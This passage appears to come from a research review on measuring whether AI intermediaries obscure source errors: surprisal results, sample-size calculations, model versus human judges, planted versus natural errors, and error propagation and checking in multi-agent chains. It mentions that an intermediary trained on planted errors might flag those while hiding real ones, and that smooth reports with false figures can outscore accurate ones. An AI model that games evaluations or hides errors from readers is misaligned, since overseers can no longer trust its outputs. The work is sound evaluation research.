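Overall, fewer than 0.1% of answers mentioned a substitution. When models commented on the odd word, they usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. An intermediary may therefore flag a real error but misidentify its cause.

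Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text it went on to write. For all 19 models, average surprisal was higher after a swap than in an untouched answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability was about 42% lower. A rise in surprisal did not guarantee that the model would warn the reader. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but flagged only 13% of its altered answers, and Mistral-Small-24B had the second largest but flagged 3%.

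The benchmark is only a rough guide to how an intermediary would treat a source's errors. The models were continuing their own text, not rewriting someone else's, and a stray "scarf" is far more obvious than a wrong dose. The program also kept replacing "the" in any comment a model made, which would make it hard for the model to explain clearly. Cetoli didn't test the strongest models, and no person checked the labels.

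### How many items

Suppose readers catch 30% of the wrong outputs in the originals, and the team wants to detect a fall to 15%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of wrong outputs it needs in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

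Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.15, and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Each condition needs about 121 wrong outputs if every judgment is independent.

That is enough to detect a fall in hits, but not to show that readers have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If false alarms stay at 5%, the same fall lowers d′ from 1.12 to 0.61. By the standard approximation for the uncertainty in d′, the team would need about 390 wrong and 390 right outputs per condition to detect this drop reliably. With 121 of each, the team would detect it only about a third of the time.

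Judgments are rarely independent, because some readers are more suspicious than others and some errors are easier to spot. If each reader judges m wrong outputs, and two judgments by the same reader have a correlation of ρ, the team has to multiply the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each reader judges ten outputs and the correlation among a reader's judgments is 0.1, the number of judgments needed per condition rises from 121 to 230, which takes 23 readers. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each participant a single item. This also prevented participants from becoming more alert after finding an error, but it required a new participant for every judgment.

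The same formula applies when several readers judge the same item. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, differences in difficulty between forecasts accounted for about 89% of the variation in accuracy, as calculated from their published model. More judgments of the same forecast therefore added little information.

Using the same items in both conditions helps because the team can compare each item with itself. Suppose each item gets one reader per condition, and 18% of the errors are caught only in the original and 3% only in the rewrite. The share of errors caught still falls by 15 points, but about 71 wrong items are enough to detect the fall. The same calculation would require 124 if the two verdicts on each item were unrelated. A statistical model with separate terms for readers and items can account for repeated judgments by the same reader and of the same item.

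The intermediary's output may also vary from run to run. When Bu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment, the results differed by up to 4 items in 120, even though they had set the model to choose the most probable word every time. A team should run the intermediary more than once to tell such variation from a real effect.

### People or models as readers

Language models can adequately compare a rewrite with its source because they are given both texts. Using one in place of a human reader is riskier because it may not need the text.

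Suppose nurses catch 60% of wrong doses in the originals but only 10% in the rewrites. A model that knows every drug's standard dose might catch 95% in both. A test that used this model as the reader would show no harm, even though the intermediary had removed nearly every cue the nurses relied on.

To check for this, the team can show the model each question and final answer without the working. If it judges them almost as well as with the full text, it is solving the problem itself and is a poor stand-in for someone who can't solve it. A model that can barely do the task, like the judges of the energy forecasts, is also a poor choice, because it would do badly with either text.

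Zhu and colleagues chose their model raters by how well they agreed with students. They balanced the test items by whether the answer was right and whether the models had judged it correctly without an explanation, so that easy items wouldn't dominate. A team testing an intermediary should also compare how much the rewrites change the accuracy of model raters and of people. A model and a group of nurses might be equally accurate on average, even if only the nurses do worse with the rewrites.

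Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges matched people on broad qualities but were less reliable at verifying numbers, which a dosing test would depend on.

Model judges can also change their verdicts between runs. Park and colleagues ran one judge five times on each flawed explanation in a set. It identified contradictions in every run but missing steps in only 28.4% of runs, and it found only 42% of the missing steps at least once. A single run could therefore make a cue look lost when the judge had only missed it.

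Instructions also affect how many errors readers find. In the manuscript test, telling the two models to verify the content raised the share of errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. If readers of the rewrites got a more demanding prompt than readers of the originals, the difference in prompts could easily mask the harm done by an intermediary.

### Planted and natural errors

When a team plants an error, it knows what is wrong and where, and it can make two versions of the output that differ only in that error. But a planted error may not resemble the source's own mistakes. For example, changing one number and leaving the later steps alone creates a contradiction, whereas a source that made the same mistake would probably have used the wrong number in the later steps too.

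Errors written by a language model aren't necessarily more natural. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) had a model write errors in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the errors were often implausible or accompanied by text acknowledging the mistake.

They instead used a program to insert wrong steps into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, following each wrong step with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained three small models on these solutions to catch mistakes, then tested whether the models recognized new planted errors and errors that a similar model had made on its own.

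| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Unrealistic errors don't fully explain the drop. For 99% of Gemma-3's natural multiplication errors, the program produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 attempts. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that random insertion doesn't reproduce. Even when Qwen2.5 recognized a natural multiplication error, it often failed to correct the error and sometimes repeated it.

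A developer who trains an intermediary on a test's planted errors could likewise end up with a model that flags those errors but hides the source's real ones. A rising score on planted errors would not reveal this problem. The models in this experiment had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking solutions in their own style, so the rates may not apply to a large model rewriting another system's output.

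A safer test includes natural errors that the developer never uses for training. An expert can collect the source's real mistakes and correct each one with as few changes as possible, so that each mistake and its correction form a matched pair. The team should report results for planted and natural errors separately. Planted errors can supply the many examples needed to measure small effects, and natural errors show whether the results carry over to real mistakes.

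### Errors in a chain of models

When several models handle an output in turn, a team can repeat the test after every step to find where an error becomes hard to see. Singh and Pawar ran this test on a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Right after the first step, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions. The table shows how many of these errors GPT-4o found without the filings, and how many a program found by comparing figures with reference data.

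| Text examined | GPT-4o | Program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst used the figures. In one example, a false cost of $71.2 billion became "an 8.3% YoY increase". A reader can check that percentage only by finding the underlying figures and redoing the calculation.

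Some of the 23.7% of errors that neither method found at the end may no longer have been in the report, although Singh and Pawar describe them all as having survived undetected. When they ran the chain on a different model without checks, 39% of the planted errors were gone by the last step. The four scores in the table above would separate hidden errors from lost or repaired ones. Singh and Pawar also give no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, so the model's falling hit rate might partly reflect a change in its threshold for flagging errors.

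The researchers then added automatic checks after each agent. With these checks, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final reports, compared with 58.4% when the program checked only at the end. The researchers conclude that timing matters more than the method of checking. However, the design didn't let the final check correct anything, so it couldn't have reduced the number of errors much. When the last of the three checks ran, 24.6% of the errors were still in the text, and it caught about 43% of those. The researchers also report that 89.3% of errors escaped this check, but most of those were already gone from the text before it ran.

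The checks lowered the reports' average quality rating from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of cases where a check caught an error, the next agent left out the wrong figure without adding the right one, leaving a gap. The evaluator rated consistency without knowing the true figures, so it could score a smooth report with a false number higher than an accurate one with a gap. A team that chose its intermediary by such ratings might well pick the one that hides more errors.

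Testing every possible chain may not always be necessary. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared paired runs with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed. Combining these measurements predicted which set-ups were most sensitive to errors, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual sensitivity. Sensitivity here measures how much the final text changed, so it doesn't show whether a reader could tell that the text was wrong.

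Giving later agents the original problem also helps. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, each agent normally saw only the message from the one before it. With an error planted at the first stage, the Qwen3-14B pipeline got 21% of the answers right, but 60% when all the later agents could see the problem. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank, so the extra text alone didn't explain the improvement. Adding an inspector that couldn't see the problem didn't change the outcome of any item on either Qwen model.

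These are gains in accuracy, though, not in detectability. An agent that has the original problem can ignore the faulty message and solve the problem again, in which case the reader never learns that the first agent was wrong.

Wang and colleagues looked for natural errors in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. They had Claude read each run in full and trace the failure back to its origin. The error typically arose in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something later contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

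People had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the error's origin earlier in 37 of them. Both may be right, since an error can arise before the step that makes failure certain. But no person checked Claude's judgments about the unused evidence. The sample also contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often successful runs include similar contradictions. If they are common, a monitor that stopped the run at every one would interrupt a lot of sound work.
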